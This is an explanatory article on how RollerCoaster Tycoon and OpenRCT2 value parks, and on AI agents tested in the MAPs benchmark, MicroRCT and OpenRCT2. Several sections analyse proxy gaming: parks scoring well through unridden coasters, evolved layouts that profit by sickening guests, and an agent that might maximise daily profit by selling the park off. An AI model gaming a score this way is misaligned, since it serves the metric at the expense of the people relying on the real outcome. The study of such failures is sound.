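According to OpenRCT2's source code, a scenario can set any of eleven goals, four of which involve money. The player may have to reach a certain park value by a given date, repay the park's loan and reach a certain park value, or earn a certain monthly income from either ride tickets or shops. No goal uses profit, although the game's finance window plots it every week, according to OpenRCT2's *Finances*.

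*Park value* is the game's estimate of what the park's rides and guests are worth. *Company value* is park value plus cash, minus the loan. The game shows it next to every scenario the player has completed, so it serves as a kind of final score. Taking out a loan doesn't change company value, because the cash and the debt cancel out, but spending the money can, depending on how the game values what the player buys.

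### How the game values a ride

The formula for park value starts from a *ride value*, which also determines what guests will pay for a ticket. It ignores what the rides cost, although one player in a 2024 forum thread, *How do you guys get the park value?*, describes park value as largely the sum of those costs. Deurklink's *Guide* to ticket prices shows how the game calculates ride value from the ride's excitement, intensity and nausea ratings. It multiplies each rating by a number for the type of ride, divides by 10.24 and rounds down.

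For a giga coaster, a very tall steel coaster, the multipliers are 51, 32 and 10. A coaster rated 8.00 for excitement, 5.50 for intensity and 4.00 for nausea gets 39 + 17 + 3 = 59. In its first five months the game multiplies this by 1.5 and rounds down again, so the new coaster has a ride value of 88.

Deurklink's *Guide* to park value, which uses the code of March 2018, gives the next step:

contribution to park value = (ride value × 10) × (riders in the last five minutes + 4 × type bonus) ÷ 10

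The type bonus is the same fixed number that raises the suggested guest maximum, and for a giga coaster it is 120. With 100 recent riders, the new coaster contributes 88 × (100 + 480) = $51,040. (The guide misprints this as 51,400.) The game adds up the values of all the rides and adds $7 for each guest in the park.

With no riders, the same coaster would still contribute 88 × 480 = $42,240, or 83% as much. The formula has no term for whether a ride is open or working. A breakdown, like rain, lowers the contribution only by reducing the number of recent riders. Even a permanent breakdown would therefore reduce this coaster's contribution by at most 17%, not counting the effect of ageing.

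Players make use of this. For park value goals, Deurklink's *Guide* to speedrunning recommends building many small roller coasters and, if money allows, leaving them in test mode, in which trains run without guests. The player then doesn't need to connect the coasters to a path unless one breaks down.

If the giga coaster costs a hypothetical $20,000 and the player borrows all of it, park value rises by $42,240 and company value by $22,240 before anyone rides it. If the player never opens the coaster, the park has more debt and no income from the ride. This is a proxy failure under the stricter test because the park would score lower without the coaster but be better able to cover its costs.

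Repaying the loan is a useful extra condition, but a player can meet it by stripping the park. Fandom's *Scenario Guide* describes a quick method for one scenario, which is to demolish every ride, shop and stall at the start and clear the debt with the proceeds. Goals that combine the loan with park value have no deadline, so the player has plenty of time to rebuild.

If a park has two or more rides of the same type, each loses a quarter of its ride value. A second identical coaster therefore adds only half as much value as the first, though each one after that adds three-quarters as much.

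The programmers set the type bonus by judgment and can change it. In *I think RMC Hybrid's ride bonus value is too low*, a player complained that a modern hybrid coaster had a bonus of only 80, compared with 105 for an ordinary wooden one. Andrew781 replied that someone had apparently raised it to 120 in a development version without recording the change. That would increase a hybrid coaster's contribution to park value by half if the coaster had no riders.

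### Extreme rides as assets

Ride value rises with intensity and nausea as well as excitement, even when a ride becomes too rough for most guests. Deurklink describes this as a way to abuse the formula and recommends building a few very tall drop towers to do it cheaply.

Tight, unbanked turns have a similar effect. According to the project's wiki, which jensj12 quotes in *Coaster rating bugs out*, a thread Wuis began in 2016, sideways forces above 2.8 g add 3.75 to a ride's intensity and 2 to its nausea. If the giga coaster's excitement stays the same, these additions give it an intensity of 9.25, a nausea rating of 6.00 and a ride value of 72, or 108 when new. The rougher coaster contributes $51,840 with no riders, slightly more than the original did with 100.

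The game does penalize more extreme rides. According to *Ride excitement / intensity / nausea*, an intensity just over 10 reduces excitement by 25%, and higher intensities reduce it more. Sideways forces above 3.1 g also halve it. But intensity has no upper limit. In the worst case, a giga coaster with no excitement, an intensity of 18 and the original nausea rating of 4.00 would have a base value of 59, the same as the good coaster, and any further intensity would increase its value.

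Few guests would board such a ride. Each guest has a preferred range of intensity, and even those whose range includes an extreme ride are less likely to choose it. Guests in the Gentle Glen scenario all prefer an intensity below 4, while those in Extreme Heights want more than 9. The coaster with an intensity of 9.25 might attract many riders in Extreme Heights and none in Gentle Glen, but park value would differ only because of the number of riders.

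This makes extreme rides a bigger problem for park value than for ticket income, because a player earns ticket income only from rides that guests will go on.

### Ticket prices and the age of a ride

Guests refuse a ride when its price reaches a fixed limit, which in dollars is a fifth of its ride value. Deurklink tested this with a giga coaster whose calculated limit was 18.60, and guests boarded at 18.50 but not at 18.60. Guests consider a ride very good value if it costs less than a quarter of the limit, so a manager who wants happy guests should charge much less than one who wants the most money.

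Graham (2017), in *Revamp ride values*, pointed out that happiness affects what guests buy in shops but not how much they will pay for a ride, and proposed changing this. A miserable guest with enough cash will therefore pay as much for a coaster as a delighted one. Guests will also pay any price for a new ride until the game has calculated its value.

Age has a much larger effect than mood. The table follows the giga coaster with the base value of 59, assuming its ratings and number of riders stay the same. A game year has eight months, so 128 months is 16 years.

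| Age in months | Ride value | Price guests refuse | Park value with 100 riders | Park value with no riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 88 | $17.60 | $51,040 | $42,240 |
| 13 to 40 | 59 | $11.80 | $34,220 | $28,320 |
| 50 | 44 | $8.80 | $25,520 | $21,120 |
| 128 to 200 | 4 | $0.80 | $2,320 | $1,920 |
| Over 200 | 33 | $6.60 | $19,140 | $15,840 |

The partial recovery after 200 months presumably represents affection for classic rides. Ridership also falls with age. In *Newb question ride ageing*, Myxtro (2017) asked whether old rides still lost their guests. Broxzier answered that trains should be at least half full after five years, but that popularity keeps dropping until the ride is 25 years old.

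A player with a park value deadline therefore benefits from building late. For a deadline at the end of October, coasters built in June or later still count as new. A player in *Park Value in RCT2?*, a thread on CoasterBuzz, was puzzled when the park's value fell sharply in August of the first year. The game starts in March, so rides that opened in the first month would have turned five months old in August. This probably explains the drop, which could have happened without any problem in the park.

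The original game let parks charge even more for new rides. Guests would pay a flat $6 or so extra for a new ride if it was the only one of its type in the park. In Graham's example, a park could charge $7 for a tiny new maze worth about $1. Graham says this flaw made some scenarios extremely easy, and completed one of them, Dusty Greens, in two months. In April 2017, OpenRCT2 adopted Graham's fix, which replaced the flat bonus with the multiplier of 1.5 and cut the price of the new maze to $1.50.

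### Why rebuilding can beat maintenance

Each inspection restores at most a quarter of the lost reliability, and jensj12 added in reply to flp that rides lose reliability faster as they get older. These two rules explain why flp's rides kept breaking down despite an inspection every ten minutes.

Suppose a ride loses 2 percentage points of reliability between inspections, and each inspection restores a full quarter of the shortfall. Just before each inspection, the ride settles at 8 points below full reliability, where the 2 points restored match the 2 points lost. The shortfall always settles at four times the loss between inspections. If age doubles the rate of wear, the shortfall doubles to 16 points with the same mechanics on the same schedule. Stretching the interval to an hour instead would raise it to 48.

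Low reliability also makes rare accidents more likely. In *Brake failure probability, breakdown rate, reverser coaster crash speeds*, CSEverett (2021) describes running a large park for 20 game years and refurbishing rides before they fell much below 50% reliability. A ride broke down every few minutes, but none of about a hundred breakdowns was a brake failure. Later, once coasters were below 50% reliability and more than two years old, brake failures caused two crashes. CSEverett estimated that a park with about ten such coasters would have one brake failure a year. This is one player's experience, and the estimate is based on very few failures.

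Mechanics can slow an old ride's loss of reliability, but they can't restore the price the park can charge for it. If 150 guests a month ride the giga coaster, replacing it at 50 months lets the park charge $17.50 instead of $8.70 and earn an extra $1,320 a month, or $6,600 over the first five months, before counting any gain from fewer breakdowns. The replacement also doubles the coaster's contribution to park value. If demolishing and rebuilding costs less than $6,600 after the refund for the old ride, the replacement pays for itself before the new-ride bonus ends.

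Fandom's *Scenario Guide* recommends doing this with any ride more than three years old, but a rebuilt ride doesn't always match the original. Replying to Wuis, Kevdog3700 reported rebuilding a wooden coaster on the same spot to stop it breaking down. Its intensity rose from the high 9s to about 10.7, enough to trigger the excitement penalty.

A player who replaces an old ride to raise park value may be managing the park well. The new ride is more reliable and more popular, so the park's condition improves along with its value.

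### What cutting mechanics does to income

Whether a manager can profit by dismissing mechanics depends on what limits guests' spending. Suppose a park has twelve rides, all 13 months old, so that ageing won't change their prices over the next 16 months (two game years). The park earns $7,000 a month from ride tickets. Fandom's *RollerCoaster Tycoon* suggests one mechanic for about every four ride exits, so the park employs three, at an assumed $80 a month each.

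One manager keeps all three, and the rides' uptime stays at 97%. The other dismisses two, and uptime falls by two percentage points a month until it reaches 65%. These rates are invented.

If guests leave with money they would have spent on more rides, ticket income falls in proportion to uptime. But guests who spend everything they bring just switch to another ride when one is broken, so 175 arrivals a month with $40 each for rides bring in $7,000 however many rides are broken, as long as they can find enough working rides to spend it on.

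| Ticket income less mechanics' wages | Keeps three mechanics | Keeps one, guests short of rides | Keeps one, guests short of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $6,760 | $6,776 | $6,920 |
| Month 8 | $6,760 | $5,765 | $6,920 |
| Month 16 | $6,760 | $4,611 | $6,920 |
| Two-year total | $108,160 | $91,091 | $110,720 |

When a park has too few rides for its guests, a manager who cuts mechanics is $16 ahead after the first month but behind from the second month on. By the end of the second year, the cut has saved $2,560 in wages and lost more than $19,000 in ticket sales. Anyone watching monthly income would notice the loss quickly.

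When guests are short of cash, the cut is profitable every month. Over two years, the manager earns 2.4% more while the rides lose a third of their running time. This proxy failure is numerically small, but it can't be seen in ticket income.

The second case is probably common in parks that charge the highest possible prices. Bouchacha, who made a spreadsheet from Deurklink's price formula, reported that it turned guests into "juicy oranges that you squeeze dry of every single penny" and that many then complained of running out of money. Ticket income may therefore depend less on whether the rides work as a manager gets better at setting prices.

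Guests could also keep arriving in this example. With 900 guests, 65% uptime and nothing else wrong, the park rating would still be 999 after the penalty for downtime. But broken rides add nothing to the suggested guest maximum. If breakdowns push that maximum below the number of guests in the park, ordinary arrivals fall to a quarter of their usual rate until the rides are fixed or enough guests leave.

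A fatal crash would also change the result. With the rating at 999 and no points to spare, it would lower the rating to 799 and arrivals from 175 a month to about 162. At $40 per guest, the park would lose about $520 a month at first, more than three times what it saved in wages, and the damaged coaster would also need attention.

### When high revenue is a sign of health

Shop sales are a better guide to how guests feel than ticket sales, because happy guests are more likely to buy things. If souvenir sales fall while the number of guests stays steady, that may be an early sign of trouble. The owner still has to allow for the weather, since a park can charge $20 for an umbrella when it rains.

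Entrance fees are even less informative, because guests pay them before they see a dirty path or wait for a broken coaster. The player invalio, who made the price calculator *RCT2 Fleecer*, checked the code and found that the fee guests will accept depends only on the value of the open rides. Litter and vandalism don't affect that fee, so they can reduce gate income only by lowering the park rating enough to slow arrivals.

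That correction can take a long time to begin, because a busy park may have to lose hundreds of rating points before arrivals slow. The number of guests in the park then falls gradually. If 40% leave each month, it takes about 1.4 months to move halfway to its new level. Admission income falls as soon as arrivals slow, but shops and rides can keep selling to guests who came earlier and still have money.

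An income goal can also make a player give up revenue that doesn't count toward it. For ticket income goals, Deurklink advises against putting photo sections on coasters, because guests should spend all their money on more rides. For shop income goals, the advice is the opposite, because the game counts ride photos as shop sales. A guest with $40 may spend all of it in either case.

Fandom's *Scenario Guide* suggests speeding up one scenario by demolishing the food stalls, drink stalls and toilets so that guests leave sooner and make room for new ones. Under the arrival rules, this helps mainly when the park is over its suggested maximum, because removing guests can then quadruple ordinary arrivals. This is a clear case of raising income by making the park worse, although the player can rebuild the toilets fairly cheaply afterwards.

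A park with a high value can still lose money. In the discussion of *RCT2 Fleecer*, IceKnight366 describes a huge park with plenty of rides, worth $1,330,000, with the maximum of 200 staff and an entrance fee that cheats had raised to $650. Wages alone came to $13,000 a month. The 10 to 15 guests who arrived each month paid less than $10,000 in entrance fees, and after shop sales and running costs IceKnight366 put the monthly loss at $3,700.

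## How AI agents ran Mini Amusement Parks

A game's rules can show that neglect would be profitable, but finding out whether agents would choose it requires letting them play and looking at the parks they produce. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had five language models from 2025 play MAPs: OpenAI's GPT-5 and its small, cheap version GPT-5 Nano, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

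### What the agents had to do

Each model managed a park for 50 days in easy mode or 100 days in medium mode, taking one action a day. It could build, move or sell something, hire or dismiss a worker, change a price, set research, survey guests or wait. The prompt contained the game's manual and the goal, which was to maximise park value. In MAPs, park value means cash plus the resale price of rides and shops and a small allowance for research. Every day the model received a text description of the park and a record of its last five states and actions, then wrote down a thought and chose an action.

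Rides, shops and staff come in four grades, from cheapest to most expensive: yellow, blue, green and red. All are available from the start in easy mode, but in medium mode the player starts with only the yellow ones and must pay for research to unlock the rest.

The agents played three runs on each of three maps they hadn't seen before: The Islands, Ribs and Zig Zag. In some experiments, the model first practised for 100 days on other maps, in a sandbox mode where it could undo a day or give itself almost unlimited money. It took notes during practice and could read them during the real game.

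The July 2026 revision of the paper adds two agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Their reward was the daily change in park value. Over a whole game, those changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so the play that earns the most reward also earns the highest official score, unless the training gives less weight to later days.

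The human scores come from a public online leaderboard, where players can retry a map as often as they like and share strategies. Each agent, however, started every run afresh. An agent that reaches 9% of the human score therefore did much worse than a practised player, but nobody knows how it compares with a person playing the map for the first time.

### Low scores and wide spreads

GPT-5 did best, with 8.80% of the human score on easy and 4.44% on medium. Sandbox practice raised its medium score to 6.52%. The simplified version of the trained agent almost matched GPT-5 on easy, with 7.83%, but reached only 2.08% on medium.

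These averages hide large differences between maps. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gives the average final park values in dollars. These are the medium results:

| | The Islands | Ribs | Zig Zag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $79,194 | $177,940 | $21,963 |
| GPT-5 after practice | $173,657 | $240,658 | $29,821 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $31,265 | $24,141 | $10,868 |
| Grok 4 | $20,511 | $11,523 | $2,379 |
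| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $23,554 | $7,995 | $5,344 |
| Human score | $4,262,963 | $1,037,310 | $887,772 |

Without practice, GPT-5 earned 17% of the human score on the Ribs map but only about 2% on each of the others. Its average was 7.16%, with a standard deviation of 8.36 points, and most of that spread comes from differences between maps.

A single run can also strongly affect an agent's average. Grok 4 averaged $122,871 on The Islands in easy mode, with a standard deviation of $190,128. With three runs, these figures imply that one park ended at about $342,000 and the other two at about $27,000 combined. The best run reached 45% of the human score at the time. Such results are a weak basis for ranking Grok 4, Claude and Gemini, although GPT-5's lead over them in medium mode is fairly consistent.

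Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues first reported that humans outscored the best agent by a factor of 6.5 on easy and 9.8 on medium, then raised those factors to 11.4 and 15.3 in a revision. The gap seems to have widened because human scores rose, not because the agents got worse. On medium, the old dollar figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano give the new percentages almost exactly if the human score on Ribs nearly doubled, to about $2 million, and the other two human scores stayed the same. On easy, the main change seems to be on The Islands, where the human score must have more than tripled. An agent's percentage can therefore fall simply because people have found better ways to play.

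No MAPs scores for newer models seem to be public as of December 2026. Models have improved a lot since these runs, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would score, and the mistakes GPT-5 made are more interesting than the size of its shortfall.

### How GPT-5 outgrew its janitors

GPT-5 built the most aggressively of the five models. It waited on 2.65% of its turns, while Claude and Gemini waited on more than 40%. It also placed its attractions fairly close together near the entrance, and its parks earned more early in the game than the other models' parks.

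It then kept adding rides. In some runs it built as many as ten copies of the same ride, typically a yellow or blue roller coaster. When it paid for research, it tended to begin with the blue roller coaster, which costs $18,000 to build. In one run, it built its first blue coaster 16 days after unlocking it. Once it could build blue coasters, it usually built nothing else.

The new rides drew large crowds, but GPT-5 still had only yellow staff, who couldn't keep the park clean or the rides repaired. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that a busy day left the park dirty, so few guests came the next day. The janitors then had less to clean and caught up, and the crowd returned the day after. GPT-5 didn't research better staff and kept building, despite the lost visitors and the game's penalty for duplicate rides.

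The manual shows how quickly a park can outgrow its janitors. At the listed cleaning rate, one yellow janitor can restore at most 14 tiles a day, and fewer after time spent walking. Two janitors can restore 28. With that limit, two lines are enough to reproduce the swing:

guests today = guests a clean park would attract − 25 × dirt left last night

dirt left tonight = dirt left last night + 0.1 × guests today − 28

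Dirt is measured in tiles and can't fall below zero. The 28 comes from the manual, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose a clean park attracts 400 guests a day. On the first day, they foul 40 tiles, and the janitors leave 12 of them dirty. Those 12 tiles keep 300 guests away on the second day. The 100 who come foul another 10 tiles, the janitors clean everything, and 400 guests arrive again on the third day.

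The manager can now either hire a third janitor or add a ride that would raise the number of guests to 440 if the park were clean.

| | Busy days | Quiet days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two janitors | 400 | 100 | 250 |
| Two janitors and a new ride | 440 | 40 | 240 |
| Three janitors, no new ride | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The new ride gives the park its best day so far but lowers its average attendance. A manager who remembered only the busy days would think the ride had worked, and would build another.

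The swing continues in this example because guests overreact to dirt. Each dirty tile keeps away 25 guests, who would have dirtied 2.5 tiles between them. If a dirty tile kept away fewer than 20 guests, the swing would die out and attendance would settle at 280, the number that two janitors can clean up after. A new ride wouldn't help then either, because cleaning would still limit attendance.

The third janitor pays for itself if guests spend about $7 each, as they did on the sample day printed in the paper. The extra 150 guests a day would bring in about $1,050, while the additional cleaning would cost about $560 in wages and supplies. Blue janitors would be cheaper, because supplies cost the same per cleaning action for every grade of janitor and a blue janitor cleans nearly three times as much per action. Cleaning 40 tiles a day costs about $1,500 with three yellow janitors and about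 $730 with two blue ones.

GPT-5 had the information it needed to notice the problem. The daily description included the number of guests, the lowest cleanliness in the park and the lowest uptime of any ride. If attendance alternated every day, any five-day record would contain at least two busy days and two quiet ones.

### Credit for the wrong action

Swings in attendance also make it hard to learn from experience. In the invented example, a quiet day is followed by one with four times as many guests whatever the manager does, so painting a bench would appear to work as well as hiring a janitor.

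A rise in the park rating seems to have misled the agents in the sandbox. GPT-5 increased the stock of a cash machine, saw the rating rise the next day and noted that stocking such machines supports the rating. But cash machines affect how much money guests can spend, not the rating. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that the rating may have recovered by itself, as it does when a dirty park loses guests and becomes cleaner.

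Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake with a food shop. The park's rating rose from 11.36 to 46.02 after Claude built the shop, and Claude credited the increase to feeding hungry guests. But only about one guest in three had visited a food shop. The researchers think the increase was far too large for one shop and was more likely caused by a rebound in cleanliness. In another note, Claude blamed a third carousel for a drop in the rating from 37.49 to 31.62. A new ride can't lower the rating on the day it opens, so dirt is again the more likely cause.

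Grok 4 misread its profit after selling a duplicate roller coaster. It noted that the park had gone from a daily loss of $18,880 to a daily profit of $6,966, but over the same two days the number of guests fell from 114 to 84 and the rating from 24.18 to 19.18. According to the researchers, the change in profit probably came from buying the coaster one day and selling it the next.

The prices in the manual support them. The sale reduced the park's ride capacity by 12, which matches a blue roller coaster, a ride that costs $18,000 and resells for $11,880. Excluding the purchase and sale, the park lost $880 on the first day and $4,914 on the second. Grok 4 had recorded a worsening loss as an improvement, and had also lost $6,120 on the coaster.

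The same habit led to hasty sales during the evaluation runs. Claude, and to a lesser extent Grok 4, sometimes built an attraction and sold it immediately, even though a sale returns only 66% of the building price. Claude also sold attractions and rebuilt them elsewhere, although moving them is free.

In one run, Grok 4 built a souvenir shop near the entrance, an excellent location for one. It ordered 43 souvenirs at $4 each for the first day, spending $172, and sold two for a total of $30. It then sold the shop and recovered $165. If it had ordered only five souvenirs, the same two sales would have made a profit of $10.

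Daily profit in MAPs is therefore a bad target, even for an agent whose only goal is money. It counts a purchase as a loss and a sale as a gain, so selling off the park looks profitable every day until there is nothing left to sell. An agent that maximised daily profit would be a case of proxy failure in the strict sense, because the profit figure would rise while the park shrank. Grok 4's note is some evidence of this behaviour, but a single note from a practice session doesn't show that it generally played this way.

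Practice often made the agents worse, perhaps because of notes like these. In the first version of the paper, Claude's score on easy fell from 4.53% to 0.83% after practice and Grok 4's fell from 6.62% to 2.66%, although Grok 4 improved on medium. Formatting errors may also explain Claude's drop. In six of its nine runs after practice, it repeatedly failed to format its answers correctly and eventually chose to wait until the game ended.

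### Why hardly anyone researched staff

Expert human players usually research every kind of ride, shop and worker to at least the blue grade. Among the agents, only GPT-5 researched staff, and only after practising in the sandbox. The first version of the paper mentions one case, in which GPT-5 unlocked blue janitors and mechanics.

The manual may partly explain why agents so rarely researched staff. According to one passage, players can research staff, but the instructions for the research action list only six permitted topics, all rides or shops. A model that followed those instructions literally would never research janitors. The daily description of the park did list janitors, mechanics and specialists among the topics, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction. It makes sense that the only agent to research staff had been able to experiment first.

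Research was also expensive for parks of this size. The slowest setting costs $2,000 a day and the fastest $32,000. In the sandbox, Gemini noted that one day at the fastest setting had unlocked a blue grade. GPT-5's medium parks on Zig Zag were worth about $22,000 at the end, so a day at that setting would have been too expensive for most of the game. It was too expensive for the other models nearly everywhere.

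GPT-5 is easier to fault for its hiring. A yellow janitor is cheap and needs no research, and after practice GPT-5 had written in its notes that cleaning staff must grow with the number of guests. But a hire uses up the day's only action, and GPT-5 generally used its actions to build.

### Proxy failure or poor play

Skyfall AI's launch post for MAPs, *Can current AI systems actually run a business?*, lists "chasing flashy upgrades instead of profitable ones" and ignoring maintenance among the agents' typical failures. Unlike the manager who lays off mechanics to raise revenue, GPT-5 apparently gained nothing from the neglect. Its parks were in poor condition, and it also played poorly by the official measure, park value, reaching less than a tenth of what people achieved.

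GPT-5's behavior is also almost the opposite of gaming the score. A ride costs its full price but adds only 66% of that price to park value, so buying ten blue coasters immediately lowers the score by $61,200. An agent raising the score at the park's expense would stop building once a new ride no longer had time to earn back the difference, then spend less on cleaning and repairs in the last few days.

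Compared with a competent manager, GPT-5 did badly on both park value and park condition. It scored higher than the more timid models, Claude and Gemini, so its expansion did raise park value compared with theirs, and the park's condition may have suffered as a result. A defender of the proxy reading could cite this comparison, but Claude and Gemini spent much of the game waiting, and a manager who does nothing on two days out of five isn't a sensible baseline.

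The case for a proxy failure is stronger if the proxy is an intermediate aim, such as the number of rides. Early in the game, nearly every new ride brings more guests and more money. GPT-5 may have learned to treat building as progress, and kept building after the park had grown too large for its janitors to keep up. That would be an extremal failure, in which a relationship that holds in small parks no longer holds in large ones. The number of rides kept rising while attendance became erratic and the park deteriorated, as the strict definition requires.

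The evidence doesn't show that GPT-5 was optimising the number of rides. Its stated objective was park value, and it may simply have believed that another coaster would increase it. The thoughts it wrote before each action could help explain its choices. If GPT-5 weighed the cost of dirt against the income from a new ride and miscalculated, that would be a planning error. If it never mentioned the falling attendance and counted rides as an achievement, the proxy reading would be more plausible.

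Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues favor short-sighted planning as the explanation for the agents' results. They argue that the agents pursued whatever looked best at the moment and didn't prepare for what a larger park would need. Their main evidence is the difference between the easy and medium modes. Humans reached higher park values on medium because they had twice as many days, but GPT-5's average fell from about $121,000 on easy to about $93,000 on medium.

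This explanation fits the missing janitors well, but not every failure. GPT-5 did plan ahead when it paid to research the blue coaster. Its mistake was researching a ride it couldn't yet afford to build. Some of its other problems involved layout rather than time. On The Islands, it repeatedly built attractions that guests couldn't reach, and on Zig Zag, it built rides that looked close together on the map but were a long walk apart.

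An experiment on placement shows how much such errors hurt performance. The researchers let GPT-5 choose what to build in easy mode but used a simple rule to decide where. The rule put new attractions close to the entrance and existing buildings, favored places beside water for rides, and put specialty shops along busy paths. In the first version's figures, GPT-5's average score rose from 13.89% to 21.55% of the human level. On Ribs, its park value rose from $168,727 to $445,397. The rule also broke up GPT-5's clusters of identical rides, so some of the gain may have come from variety. On Zig Zag, however, average park value fell by almost a third, from $38,655 to $26,673, although the runs there varied widely.

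GPT-5 also did worse without the manual. Its easy score dropped to 3.69%, and it more often sold attractions that it could have moved or restocked. Most of the evidence suggests that these parks had dirty paths and broken coasters because the agents understood the business poorly, not because they were cutting corners to raise profit.

### Four days of look-ahead

If short-sightedness was the main problem, agents should do better when they can see the consequences of their actions before they act. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 Nano. Each day, the agent simulated five possible four-day futures, then took the first action from the one that turned out best.

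In one version of the experiment, the simulator predicted the game perfectly. This more than tripled GPT-5 Nano's very low scores without any change to the model, from 0.29% to 0.96% of the human level on easy and from 0.44% to 1.60% on medium.

The improvement depended heavily on the map. By the dollar figures in the first version, the average value of a medium park on The Islands rose from $4,367 to $93,305, more than GPT-5 achieved there without practice. On Ribs and Zig Zag, the value roughly doubled.

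The other version replaced the perfect simulator with a learned one. It used WALL-E, an existing method in which a language model predicts what will happen next and rules learned from earlier play correct its predictions. With this simulator, GPT-5 Nano's parks on easy difficulty ended with average values between $373 and $681, compared with $2,068 to $2,960 without look-ahead. A game also took about seven and a half hours instead of 22 minutes, and cost about $7 instead of 13 cents. Planning ahead seems to help only when the predictions are reasonably good, and the agents' notes on food shops and cash machines suggest that their own predictions weren't.

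The improvement with the perfect simulator supports the diagnosis of short-sighted planning, but it could have other causes. An agent that tries five options and keeps the best avoids many blunders, such as building a ride that guests can't reach, so some of the gain would probably remain with a shorter look-ahead. Comparing look-aheads of one, two and four days would show how much of the gain comes from planning over more days.

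Over four days, an agent with this tool could see a swing between busy and quiet days and discover that another janitor is worth more than another coaster. Research would still look unprofitable in most cases. Slow research costs $2,000 a day and adds $1,500 to park value, so it looks like a loss of $500 a day unless it unlocks something useful within the four days. The tool could therefore correct GPT-5's hiring but probably not its neglect of staff research. The published experiment can't settle either point, because it used GPT-5 Nano, whose parks were rarely large enough to have GPT-5's problem.

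## AI agents in RollerCoaster Tycoon and its research copies

GPT-5's neglected parks in MAPs scored badly even on the measure it was told to maximise, but an older experiment in a simpler simulator produced parks that earned more by making their guests miserable. In *Exploring open-ended gameplay features with Micro RollerCoaster Tycoon*, Green, Yen and colleagues (2021) introduced MicroRCT, an open-source simulator that borrows from OpenRCT2's code. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design parks that would earn as much as possible.

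### A grid of parks

A MicroRCT park has a fixed, ring-shaped main path and 30 by 30 tiles for attractions. The algorithm chooses which rides, shops, toilets and first aid rooms to build and where to put them, and the layout can't change once guests enter. A fixed number of guests then stay until the simulation ends. They never queue, and each ride takes one tick.

An ordinary optimiser would search for the one layout with the highest takings. Green and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best layout of each kind. In one experiment, they sorted parks by the guests' average happiness at the end and by how many times guests had vomited. The algorithm works as follows:

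1. It generates a set of random parks and simulates each one for a fixed time.
2. It records each park's earnings, happiness and vomiting.
3. It rounds happiness and vomiting down to the nearest ten, which assigns the park to one cell of a grid. A park with a happiness of 213 and 74 cases of vomiting goes into the cell for 210 and 70.
4. If the cell is empty, the park takes it. If another park is already there, the one that earned more keeps the cell, and a newcomer that loses may go into a reserve.
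5. It draws parks from the grid, randomly adds or removes attractions, and simulates the results.

Green and colleagues ran each of twelve setups 20 times, for 10,000 generations per run. Half the setups had a $15,000 budget for attractions. In one comparison, the best park earned about $40,000 with this limit and $55,000 without it, probably because roller coasters bring in the most money but are expensive to build.

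Green and colleagues say they maximised profit, but they describe no wages, repairs or running costs, so their measure of profit seems to be only what guests spend.

### Sick guests who can't leave

The parks that earned the most tended to have unhappy guests and a lot of vomiting. One that earned $53,455 had a single coaster, many nauseating thrill rides and hardly any food stands. Guests start with a happiness of at least 113 on a scale that goes up to about 256, but this park's guests ended with an average of 20 and vomited 540 times.

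Another park had a large gentle ride, an exciting coaster that caused little nausea, and many food stands. Its guests vomited 70 times, their average happiness was 210, and the park earned $46,360. If both parks had the same budget, making guests happier reduced takings by only 13%. A search for the highest takings alone would have discarded this park, and its designer would never have learned how little the improvement cost. The happiest and most varied park that Green and colleagues found, in a separate experiment, earned much less, at $25,180.

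Selecting for revenue clearly favored layouts that were bad for guests. However, MicroRCT can't show a manager letting a park decline, because it models almost none of the ways a park deteriorates. Vomit does dirty the park and make guests unhappy, but Green and colleagues mention no breakdowns, wear, cleaners or mechanics. Rides work as well on the last tick as on the first, and a manager can't save wages by dismissing staff. The number of guests is also fixed, so unhappiness neither drives guests out nor reduces future attendance.

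In the full game, the sickening park would probably lose its advantage. If every guest spent the same amount, a 13% drop in guests would cancel its lead. Under RollerCoaster Tycoon 2's rules, an ordinary park with 1,000 guests, none of them happy, and no other problems has a rating of 576 and attracts 39% fewer new guests than a park rated 850 or higher. MicroRCT's omissions therefore make its best layout a misleading guide to the full game.

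### Happiness from burger stalls

One possible remedy is to add happiness to the goal. In *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021) trained agents in the same simulator to produce parks with a chosen level of guest happiness. At each step, the agent saw whether happiness needed to rise, fall or stay where it was, and it was rewarded according to how much closer the park had moved to the target since the previous step. The agents trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million frames.

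To make guests happy, the agent packed food and drink stalls around the entrance. Guests bought something as soon as they became hungry or thirsty, and each purchase raised their happiness. To make them unhappy, it put a few small thrill rides there instead. The rides were popular but made some guests vomit, and the crowd became disgusted by its surroundings.

Intermediate happiness targets were harder. The agent added first aid stalls and deleted rides from time to time, but struggled to keep happiness neutral, even though leaving the park empty would have achieved this.

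The agent did what it was rewarded for, and the experiment wasn't a test of good management. But it shows that guest happiness is easy to raise without improving the rides. If Green and colleagues had rewarded happiness as well as revenue, the evolved parks might still have had nauseating rides, with burger stalls around the gate.

### What Claude Code could and couldn't do

Language models can play the full game, which has breakdowns, staff and guests who leave. Ramp, a business software company, published *We Put Claude Code in RollerCoaster Tycoon* in January 2026. Its developers had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to OpenRCT2 through a command-line tool called rctctl. Claude typed commands to read the park's figures and to do most of what a player does with the mouse. It couldn't see the screen, so it requested maps made of letters, with P for a path, Q for a queue and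 R for a ride.

Claude was good at tasks that resembled office work. It wrote reports that combined guests' complaints with ride finances, and it reliably set prices, opened and closed rides, hired staff and started advertising campaigns. It could also place toilets and drink stalls. Its attempts to build flat rides such as carousels, which need an entrance, an exit and connecting paths, succeeded about 80% of the time.

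Claude had much more trouble with the park's layout. It struggled to find the main paths and connect rides to them. When it couldn't find a good place for a large coaster, it often put the coaster in an empty field far away and then failed to build the long path needed to reach it. It essentially couldn't handle slopes, tunnels or custom coaster designs.

A coaster that no guest can reach costs a lot and earns nothing, but it still counts toward park value. An agent scored on park value could therefore repeat this mistake, which was Claude's most expensive, and still look like a successful manager.

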